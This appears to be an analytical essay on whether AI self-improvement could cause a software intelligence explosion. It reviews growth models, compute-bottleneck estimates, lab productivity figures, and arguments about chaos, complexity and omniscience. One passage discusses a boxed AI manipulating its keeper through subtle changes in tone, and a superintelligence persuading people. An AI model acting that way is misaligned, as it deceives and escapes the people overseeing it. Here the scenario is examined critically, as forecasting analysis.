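Suppose k is 0.6. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce. If b is 0.5, the company needs only 1.8 times the workforce to maintain the same percentage growth after a doubling, so progress speeds up. If b is 0.75, it needs 2.4 times the workforce, so progress slows down.

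The table starts each case with a first doubling that takes six months.

| b | k/b | Workforce needed to keep pace after each doubling | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4 | 1.2 times | 11 days | 21 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 times | 3 months | 3 years 9 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2 times | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 2.4 times | 15 months | 8 years 4 months |

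The ratio k/b is the r that Erdil and Barnett dispute with Kokotajlo and Lifland. The first row uses roughly the value implied by the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, and the second uses Davidson's estimate. At 1.2 the acceleration is fairly gentle, saving 15 months out of 60. The eleven days in the first row are doubtful, because a company needs time to train and test each new system. Ord also shows that growth can't run to infinity unless the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero.

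The last row also matters for the energy argument. Although this case fails the test for an explosion and its progress keeps slowing, the software still becomes a thousand times more efficient in a little over eight years on the same chips, provided that so large an improvement is possible.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Researchers can't observe k or b directly, but they can estimate their ratio, r. When efficiency has been growing steadily, r equals its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency and research effort both triple every year, r is 1.

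Good data are scarce. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises estimates for several kinds of software, beginning with computer chess, and warns that software progress is rarely measured frequently. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, compare computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their ranges for the returns to software R&D run from below 1 to above it, with much of the probability above 1. They have little confidence in these ranges because the measures of both research effort and progress are very imperfect.

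Eth and Davidson (2025) relied on historical evidence of this kind in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Cunningham and colleagues cite that paper among the evidence that software progress would not accelerate with a fixed amount of research labour. AI labour could make it accelerate, but Davidson's r of 1.2 is only slightly above the threshold for acceleration.

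The margin is small compared with the variation in the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency, which range from 1.5-fold for the initial training of small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples each year, those figures give an r of 0.4 and 2.1, and the widely used estimate of threefold growth gives exactly 1. On this evidence, nobody can say with confidence which side of the threshold AI research is on.

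Davidson and Houlden's (2025) simulations for Forethought give a 57% chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one. This figure and the simulations' other odds depend on r and on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. To estimate the limits, Davidson and Houlden asked various people how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the human brain, then had others review the guesses. When readers objected that the resulting range was too narrow, one of the two agreed that the true uncertainty was much larger than the simulations allowed, and that a wider range would make a really dramatic explosion more likely. A wider range for the limits would have that effect, but a wider range for r would also raise the chance that the acceleration fades early.

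### Experiments need chips

The growth model's only input is labour, so it leaves out the chips that experiments need.

How much this matters depends on whether labour and computing are complements or substitutes. A laboratory might have 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a week. If every advance takes one researcher and one experiment, hiring another 100 researchers achieves nothing, and the two inputs are perfect complements. If a researcher can instead settle a question by thinking for a week when it would otherwise have taken an experiment, another 100 researchers are as useful as another 100 experiments a week, and the two are perfect substitutes.

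Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe where real cases fall between these extremes. It is 0 for perfect complements and infinite for perfect substitutes. If σ is above 1, more labour can raise research output without limit even when computing stays fixed, but if σ is below 1, fixed computing limits how far output can rise. The next table shows the effect of multiplying labour by 1,000, assuming that labour and computing start out equally important.

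| σ | Research output with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times | None |
| 1 | 32 times | None |
| 0.89 | 16 times | About 300 times |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a 1% fall in its relative price went with a rise of more than 1% in computing per employee, the companies were treating computing and researchers as substitutes. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

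They estimated σ in two ways. Using the raw quantity of research computing, they got 2.58, which would make labour and computing strong substitutes. But an experiment on a large model needs more computing than one on a small model, so they also counted the experiments a company could run near the size of its best models. This gave −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour and experiments are perfect complements.

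The choice between the two determines whether a software-only explosion is plausible. If σ is above 1, the condition is still that k exceeds b. If σ is below 1, growth can run away only if b is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the field advances. In that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is exactly 1, the condition depends on labour's share of the work. If that share is half, r has to exceed 2, which is well above Davidson's 1.2.

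They repeated both estimates with different data and methods.

| Version | σ with raw computing | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All the data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

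Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That description doesn't fit the first column, where the estimate of 0.89 is on the other side of 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements. The estimate is only about one standard error below 1, so the data can't distinguish between the two with those prices.

The second column has a worse problem. The companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company in every year. But the number of near-frontier experiments is research computing divided by training computing, so their assumption holds that number constant for the whole decade. They acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. The estimate isn't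 evidence that AI researchers would be useless without more chips. The worry behind it is still reasonable, since some methods that work on small models fail on large ones.

### Would the ceiling stop an explosion?

Davidson answered the compute objection in a post that Whitfill and Wu recommend as a summary of the debate. Broadly, he thinks a shortage of computing could limit how far a software explosion goes without preventing it from starting. The conditions in Whitfill and Wu's model describe the very long run, when any σ below 1 must eventually stop the acceleration. If σ is 0.89, the acceleration would stop only as research output approached 300 times its original level, and a great deal could happen before then. His reply is much weaker if σ is 0.7, because output is then limited to five times its original level.

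The ceiling could also rise if AI researchers got steadily better at extrapolating from small, carefully designed experiments to large models. Researchers who can extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's second version includes this factor but keeps it constant. Aschenbrenner and the *AI 2027* forecasters count on something like this improvement, though nobody has measured how much better than people an AI could be at extrapolating.

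The largest training runs kept growing between 2014 and 2024, so testing an idea near the frontier took more and more compute. With a fixed stock of chips, the largest run stops growing, and so does the compute needed to test an idea at that scale. The company's extra researchers don't allow it to run more experiments, but it can still run as many as before.

Software can also depend on chips in another way. Cunningham and colleagues discuss work by Gundlach and others showing that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. In an extreme case, suppose capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the level of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Improving the algorithms a hundredfold leaves it at 100, because there isn't enough compute to use them. Doubling T as well would raise it to 400. A software-only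 explosion couldn't start under these conditions, however brilliant the AI researchers were.

The evidence doesn't show that the real world is like this. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building ever larger models. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have good reason to look for methods that work at its own scale, as academic laboratories already do. Still, nearly all the data on algorithmic progress come from years when computing power was growing fast, so they are a poor guide to progress on a fixed stock.

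Software research can also run into the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes if AI speeds up only some parts of the work. Some steps also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls on the parts AI hasn't improved. They think AI will help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

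### The 15% condition

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to estimate σ by asking how much research productivity rises when AI becomes one point more capable on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if

(return to research) × (extra research effort per point) × (points gained from better algorithms) > 1

They put r, the return to research, at 1 by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. The last term comes from the relationship between training compute and index scores, which implies that a 1% gain in efficiency is worth about 0.065 points. The middle term, the gain in research productivity per point, must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

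A 1% improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 points of capability. If each point makes research 15% more productive, that raises research effort by about 1%, which leads to another 1% improvement in algorithms. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for improvements to sustain themselves this way, switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make the company's research 15% more productive.

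They estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Reaching 15% per point would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

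At 9%, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of only about 0.6%. In the model, this loop would still eventually make growth from more staff and chips about 2.4 times as fast. Below the threshold, a chip shortage therefore slows progress more with AI's help than without it, because each additional chip would have led to further gains.

### How reliable the two numbers are

The 15% threshold is less sensitive to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress than it first appears. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, r rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% estimate would meet. But with training compute also growing fourfold, effective compute would grow fortyfold a year, and the index should have risen by about 24 points annually instead of the actual 14 or so. Reducing the value of each efficiency gain to match would raise the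 threshold to about 13%. However, if better algorithms do help large models more than small ones, training compute is a poor guide to what those algorithms would achieve on their own.

The 9% is also doubtful because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold survey result behind it is very likely an overestimate. That result concerns people's own work, and labour is only part of research. One estimate they cite puts salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies total effort by only 1.6, or 3% a point. If the pace of progress tracks research effort, METR's November estimate that AI had raised Anthropic's overall pace about 1.8-fold would come to less than 4% a point.

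But an average over 16 points can hide a sharp rise at the end. Suppose AI had doubled productivity over the first 11 points and doubled it again over the last five. The average would still be 9%, but the figure for the last five points would be 15%, which is the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure is increasing, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their result is best read as moderate evidence that AI had not crossed the threshold by mid-2026.

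Burtsev (2026) independently derived a very similar threshold in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, and his analysis suggests that crossing it could be hard to notice. Rapid progress wouldn't prove that a company had crossed the threshold, because more money, staff and chips can produce the same growth curve. A company just above the threshold would also accelerate too slowly at first to look unusual, and it could fall back below the threshold as further improvements became harder to find.

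Burtsev points out that the figures for a single company leave out improvements that spread between companies through published research, shared tools and staff who change jobs. If two similar companies each got back 0.6% from their own 1% improvement and another 0.5% from their rival's, neither would sustain an acceleration alone, but together they would, because the total of 1.1% exceeds the original 1%. The 0.5% is invented for the example and may be too high for companies that guard their methods closely.

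### What the laboratories report

Most of the direct evidence on AI's role in AI research comes from companies describing their own work. Anthropic, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, reports that each of its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This shows that AI has changed how the company writes software, but it is a poor measure of research, because a longer program isn't necessarily better and many experiments need little code.

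Anthropic has also compared Claude with its human researchers at choosing the next step in AI research. It reports that Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models it released in 2025. This measure is more relevant to an explosion than lines of code, since AI researchers would make up for a lack of chips by choosing good experiments. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and picking the better option in a comparison is easier than running a research programme.

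OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. The report doesn't show how much of the final amount was useful, but a company short of chips presumably wouldn't divert so many unless it expected a benefit.

OpenAI's figure is relevant to the 15% condition because Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way to estimate the gain per point. They multiply AI labour's share of research spending by the value of extra capability relative to extra copies. Older estimates put that value between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, AI labour would have to take about half of all research spending to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would fall slightly short. Dean gave OpenBrain's AI researchers only 6% of its compute. The older estimates combine two studies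 and predate coding agents, so they may be badly out of date, but they are another reason to think 9% is too high.

In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers estimated their productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, well below the figure from Anthropic's staff. On AI research benchmarks that AI companies publish, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise something, but they often fail at complicated debugging.

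METR also tested how much progress more spending on AI labour can buy. It had an AI agent try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Each 1% improvement by human contributors cost roughly $2,500. The agent found its first improvements much more cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of computing. In the growth model, this resembles a very low k, because running more copies would mostly produce the same easy discoveries. This result comes from a single run on one small model, and a more capable agent might keep making progress for longer. But an explosion without new chips would require 600 million AI researchers to find improvements that 600,000 had missed.

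## Whether self-improvement could lead to omniscience

Some critics think the AI-risk communities expect self-improvement to go beyond better software and produce a machine that knows everything and can solve any problem. Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, told the *New York Times* in 2025 that there is no such thing as an "omniscient, omnipotent solver of every problem". He called current systems "very impressive gadgets", according to Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*.

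Pinker is right that nobody could build such a machine. But that is a problem for the forecasts only if they depend on one.

### Who expects it

Pinker had made the same complaint at greater length in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published on Aaronson's blog as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). Pinker found most descriptions of AGI either circular or mystical. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to reach a goal in a particular environment. On that definition, there are as many kinds of intelligence as there are goals and environments, and being very good at one kind doesn't make a machine good at the rest.

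He didn't say whose description he had in mind. One passage that does sound like omniscience comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim at a rate of one a second. People record about four million bits of the pattern over a month and a half. They eventually work out that it is a picture of objects in another universe, and a few more pictures over the following decades let them infer much of that universe's physics. Human civilisation stands in for the AI. The senders are slow and not very intelligent, and they never notice that the people they are talking to have outwitted them.

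Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein made very poor use of the evidence available to him. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity by the third frame, though it was "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis."

This is a very strong claim about learning from little evidence, but it falls short of omniscience. In the same story Yudkowsky accepts that data limit what anyone can deduce. A single bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so picking one theory out of a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits, however clever the reader is. He objects only to the assumption that the limit must be close to what people can do. He compares it to a supernova, whose power is also limited but still too great for a fireproof suit to protect anyone. He also said he would bet that even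 a superintelligence would fall far short of using its data fully.

Other proponents also set finite thresholds for superintelligence. Good and Bostrom wrote of a machine that far surpasses people, and Genewein and colleagues explicitly deny that an ASI would be omniscient. Ord quotes Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the word "singularity", as finding it hard to explain "how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a critique of the fastest scenarios, describes them as a jump from the ability of one person to that of human civilisation within days or hours, but doesn't describe the result as all-knowing.

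None of these writers predicts omniscience, though looser discussion in the same circles sometimes comes close. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes stories in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice in the next conversation, starting a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends in disaster. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* describes the older picture of the problem as building one "effectively-omniscient agent". Ord writes that people sometimes tacitly assume an intelligence explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence, and then reason about the result as if it were omniscient or perfectly rational. Pinker's criticism applies to this kind of reasoning but not to the dated forecasts, which all name some finite level of ability.

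### Infinity in the equations

The growth equation for software research can produce a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this result depends on assuming that improvement is perfectly smooth, with every tiny gain put to use as soon as it appears.

Each trip round a real feedback loop takes time. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, each increase in volume takes about a tenth of a second to travel back through the air, so the squeal builds in steps too short for most people to notice. In AI, one trip can mean designing, training and testing a new model, which takes months. Ord calls the time one trip takes the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear reactors.

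The difference it makes is enormous. Suppose that an AI's capability, A, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. As a smooth curve, it becomes infinite after exactly one year. Now suppose that the company makes its improvements once a year, and that each round adds A² to the total:

A(next) = A + A²

Capability then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. It grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

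To reach infinity by a certain date, the AI would have to complete infinitely many rounds before then. The rounds would therefore have to shorten quickly enough to all fit in the time available. The table shows how long a given number of rounds takes if the first takes a year.

| Length of the nth round, in years | 10 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 1 million rounds | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
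| 1 | 10 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years | Never |
| 1/n | 2.9 years | 7.5 years | 14.4 years | Never |
| 1/n² | 1.55 years | 1.64 years | 1.64 years | 1.64 years |
| 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |

In the second row, the rounds shrink towards zero, and the millionth lasts about half a minute, but their total time still grows without limit. Ord calls the requirement that the total time stay finite the "Zeno condition", after the Greek philosopher whose runner has to cover infinitely many ever shorter distances. The gains themselves must also add up to infinity, but this requirement is much easier to meet, since adding 1 each time is enough.

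Ord gives two examples to show how much the timing matters. In one, the AI multiplies its capability by 2 to the power of its current capability every round. Starting from 1, it would reach 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits. But if the nth round takes 1/n of a year, capability never becomes infinite. In the other, the nth round adds only 1/n to capability but takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 of a year, and capability becomes infinite a little over 100 years after the process begins.

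Forecasters usually track doubling times, which don't show whether this condition holds. In the example with yearly rounds, capability rises 1,807-fold in the fifth year, an average doubling time of about five weeks, even though each round still takes a year. The doubling time would keep shrinking towards zero, but capability would never become infinite. Rising growth rates don't show that growth is heading to infinity either. Ord points out that if some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, continuing that pattern would give very fast but finite growth. He suggests that AI companies should have to report their generation times, which they don't routinely publish.

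### Solomonoff's four years

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave a simple example of an explosion driven by shorter rounds in 1985. Computers had been doubling in speed at regular intervals. Suppose that AI takes over the work behind those doublings, and that the first takes two years. The AI researchers now run on machines twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year, the next in six months and the next in three. The times add up to

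2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years

and at the end of the fourth year computers are infinitely fast.

This no longer holds if a round has a minimum length. The next table compares Solomonoff's version with two others, one in which each doubling takes at least three months and one in which it takes at least a year.

| Time since the start | No minimum | Three-month minimum | One-year minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
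| 2 years | 2 times as fast | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 times | 8 times |
| 5 years | | 512 times | 16 times |
| 6 years | | 8,192 times | 32 times |

With a three-month minimum, growth settles into a steady 16-fold increase each year. That would still transform computing, but ordinary exponential growth of this kind eventually runs into shortages. A one-year minimum gives a doubling every year, which is faster than Moore's law but hardly an explosion.

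Even the last column is optimistic for hardware. Designers can't test a new manufacturing process until somebody has built the equipment. The example also assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of research, whereas the research effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold in four decades. Hans Moravec, the roboticist who made some of the early brain-based forecasts, later found that the process can reach infinity in a finite time even if speed doesn't double with every generation. It does so if the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast, which is the difference between the third and second rows of the earlier table.

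Ord thinks there is very likely some minimum time for each loop of self-improvement. Among the loops that could improve AI, developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, finding a better way to train models takes months, and rewriting the program that gives a model its tools and instructions takes seconds. The shortest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. A model that kept rewriting its own instructions would probably soon run out of useful changes, because the model itself would stay the same.

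He therefore expects any explosion to go through phases. Progress starts at the exponential pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds of improvement get shorter and growth accelerates. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress continues at a fast but steady exponential pace, then levels off. For anyone who believes in an explosion, this seems the most realistic shape, and nothing in it becomes infinite. Its steepest part could still carry AI far past human ability.

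### When a measurement becomes infinite

Some measures of AI could become infinite without a dramatic change in what the AI can do. For example, engineers often describe reliability by the average time between failures. A system that makes one mistake in every hundred tasks averages a hundred tasks between failures. If it improves to one mistake in a thousand, the average rises to a thousand, and if it stops making mistakes, the average becomes infinite, even though its success rate has risen only from 99% to 100%.

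Ord argues that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. A system with an infinite horizon would succeed at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, however long the task. It might still learn slowly from new experience or lack originality, and another system might do far harder work with much less computing power. So the AI Futures Project isn't predicting infinite intelligence when its horizon curve rises to infinity.

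Infinite efficiency wouldn't make an AI omniscient either. Much of AI's recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. Unlimited computing power would help a great deal with those, but Ord doubts it would be enough in fields where nobody can reliably score the answers.

### Where growth could stop

Ord lists several ceilings that could end an intelligence explosion, most of them well short of the limits of intelligence:

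- Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game that gave its opponent a large enough advantage, and it might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents.
- Energy and materials are limited. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows.
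- The best possible neural network may be far less capable than some other kind of program running on the same computer.
- Training data leave out a lot, especially knowledge that people have never put into words.
- The AI that starts the process may have some flaw that makes it stall earlier.

Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at quite different levels. An AI might design the best possible neural network but be unable to discover whatever comes after neural networks. This weakens arguments that assume a perfectly rational machine. But the list doesn't include estimates of how high these ceilings are, and a ceiling on silicon chips or neural networks would matter little to the forecasts if it were far above human ability.

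### What a falling apple can't show

Even with unlimited time to think, a machine can only reason from the evidence it has. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, the physicist titotal asked what anyone could learn from Yudkowsky's example of a falling apple.

A superintelligence could learn a surprising amount from a few video frames of a falling apple. If a patch of red pixels shifts more in the middle than at the edges, it could infer that the patch is a solid object turning in three dimensions. A few more frames would show the apple accelerating steadily. After that, each new frame would add much less, because the twenty-first contains almost nothing that the first twenty didn't. More data also don't help if they are the wrong data, just as a 400-megapixel camera doesn't help if the lens cap is on.

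In Newton's theory, masses attract each other, but the video doesn't show this. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. titotal's figure for the resulting acceleration is about ten times too low, but even the correct acceleration would move each apple only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. On camera, the apples seem to fall side by side without affecting each other, which looks like evidence against Newton. To explain the fall by gravity, the AI would have to suppose an unseen object some 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in view, with its centre millions of times farther away. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground attracts things, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

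Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory in the eighteenth century, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and a cage to keep out draughts. General relativity was even harder to confirm. The evidence included an error of about a hundredth of a degree per century in the predicted orbit of Mercury, and a slight bending of starlight that astronomers photographed during an eclipse.

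titotal attacks a somewhat stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. Yudkowsky wrote that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity, and a machine that worked through every simple set of physical laws would get to it eventually. But merely having a theory on a long list is of little use. To build anything with it, the machine would need a reason to prefer it to the others, and the video provides none. As a demonstration, titotal's own pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made by software that contained neither theory of gravity.

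He concedes that a real AGI would be far less constrained than one with two or three frames of video. AI systems already learn from physics textbooks, so they start with the results of Cavendish's experiment and thousands of others. The argument matters more for questions that nobody has investigated, such as whether a new drug is safe, because there may be no data from which even a perfect reasoner could work out the answer.

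### Chaos

More evidence doesn't always improve predictions much. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could calculate the whole future. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos rules this out in practice. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially until the forecast is useless. No instrument is perfectly precise, and quantum physics makes some uncertainty unavoidable, so even the predictions of a mind with unlimited computing power would eventually fail.

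If errors double at a constant rate, the value of better instruments is easy to calculate:

extra forecast = doubling time × log₂(improvement in measurement)

Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days. Making every measurement a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by about ten doublings, or 15 days, and a millionfold improvement would extend it by 30 days. Heninger and Johnson say that detailed forecasts become useless after about 10 days, so forecasting the weather a year ahead would require measurements roughly 10⁷¹ times as precise as today's.

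Even this may be too optimistic about the weather. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* describes a 1969 paper by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who concluded that some systems cannot be forecast beyond a fixed range, however small the initial error. Selz and Craig (2023) explain that small errors grow especially fast in and around storm clouds. To see why that could set a fixed limit, suppose that an error the size of a large weather system ruins a forecast in four days. An error half as wide takes two days to grow to that size, one half as wide again takes one more day, and so on. The total, 4 + 2 + 1 + ..., never exceeds eight days, so even perfect measurements could not extend the forecast beyond that. The numbers are invented, but the sum works like Solomonoff's, in which infinitely many steps fit into a fixed time.

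Chaos also occurs in much simpler systems. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom is as large as the bumper. No player can launch the ball that precisely, so nobody could plan a long game from the first shot.

A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* replies that good players keep the ball out of situations they can't control instead of trying to predict its path. This approach applies more widely, because someone who can keep correcting a system has to predict it only as far as the next correction. If errors double every 1.5 days and somebody steps in every three days, an error only quadruples before it can be corrected. The mathematician John von Neumann is supposed to have said of the weather that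 people would predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. But nobody has managed to control the weather, and influencing a system takes physical power as well as intelligence, so this strategy has limits too.

Chaotic systems can still have predictable averages. Weather records show how often it usually rains in London in July, even though nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day next July. Heninger and Johnson accept this for the simpler kinds of chaos, and add that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. In more complicated systems, though, the averages may also change unpredictably.

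Heninger and Johnson think the human brain may be one of these systems. Single neurons and small groups of them can behave chaotically, although they say it is still unclear how far this affects behaviour. If it does, an AI couldn't plan a conversation so precisely that a slight change in someone's tone of voice would set off the right chain of events weeks later. That is a good reason to reject the story about the AI in the box. But swindlers and advertisers persuade people every day without predicting their exact words, and a superintelligence could adjust its approach as the conversation went on.

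Several readers on LessWrong accepted the argument about chaos but denied that it changed much. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* said that people would ask a superintelligence for plans, and it would choose ones that didn't depend on predicting unpredictable events. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* grants that chaos limits what an ASI could do, but argues that the ASI could still outsmart humanity. That seems right as a comparison with humans, because chaos restricts people at least as much as machines and so wouldn't preserve a human advantage.

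### Problems too large to solve exactly

For some problems, the number of possible answers grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer can search through them all. One well-known example is finding the shortest route that visits each of a set of cities once and returns home. With 10 cities there are 181,440 routes to compare. With 20 there are about 6 × 10¹⁶, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need almost two years. In the same time, a computer a thousand times as fast could check all the routes for 22 cities.

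Pinker used this kind of arithmetic against Aaronson, arguing that the number of possible scientific theories must grow exponentially with their complexity, so searching through them a thousand times faster would barely help. Aaronson, who studies how hard such problems are, replied that good scientists don't search through every theory. He argued that an AI with Einstein's talent could also go straight to the promising theories, so running it faster would produce good ideas faster.

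The writer Ramez Naam applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. The new mind would be less intelligent than the AI, at 70% of its level. But Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could do better by copying itself. Naam also assumed a fixed amount of computing for each step, whereas a useful AI would probably get more. His model shows that progress can slow down sharply under some assumptions about difficulty. Those are assumptions about r, the return to research, and complexity theory cannot settle its value.

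Gwern, an independent essayist, breaks the broader argument into steps and thinks nearly every one is doubtful. The steps are that if the important problems are exponentially hard, the cleverest agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals, that solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward, and that such rewards have only small effects in the long run.

Complexity theory usually describes how hard it is to find a perfect answer in the worst case, but people seldom face the worst case or need a perfect answer. Programs have found the exact shortest tour of 85,900 locations without checking every route. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. Engineers can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that can't see as well as a person can follow lines painted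 on the floor.

Small advantages can also add up to large ones. Magnus Carlsen's highest chess rating was about 2,882, while the best program of 2016 was rated 3,358. At those ratings, the program would be expected to score about 94% against him. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. The program was far from perfect, since nobody has worked out the best way to play chess from the opening position.

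The evolution of brains suggests the same thing. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but isn't obviously 11 times better at anything. Humans have about 113 times as many as a cat. Each additional neuron presumably added less than the one before, but humans still came to dominate the planet.

Gwern's examples are better evidence that a small lead can matter than of how much it would matter. Chess has fixed rules and a winner, so a slightly better player wins again and again. Many real projects depend as much on luck, money or other people's cooperation as on skill. He accepts that anyone who wants to estimate a limit on AI would have to trace how computing power turns into ability, and ability into results. Nobody has done that well enough to give a number. Complexity theory shows that neither people nor machines can be omnipotent, and Gwern is right that it shows little else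 about the contest between them.

### A thousand years of Einstein

Aaronson's own, fairly modest example of a superintelligence is an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. In a year it would do a thousand years of Einstein's thinking. Aaronson then adds similar versions of von Neumann and other great minds, each with thousands of copies. None of them would be cleverer than a human who has actually lived or able to predict the weather next month, but Aaronson thinks they would soon be the leading intellectual force on Earth, leaving people little to do except understand and carry out their ideas.

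Aaronson argued that superintelligence is possible in principle because a computer could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Heninger and Johnson think chaos might make such a simulation vastly harder, because a simplified model of a chaotic neuron may not be good enough. But the simulation would only have to be as good at physics as Einstein; it wouldn't need to reproduce his exact thoughts. Aaronson also doesn't expect anyone to build AI by copying brains.

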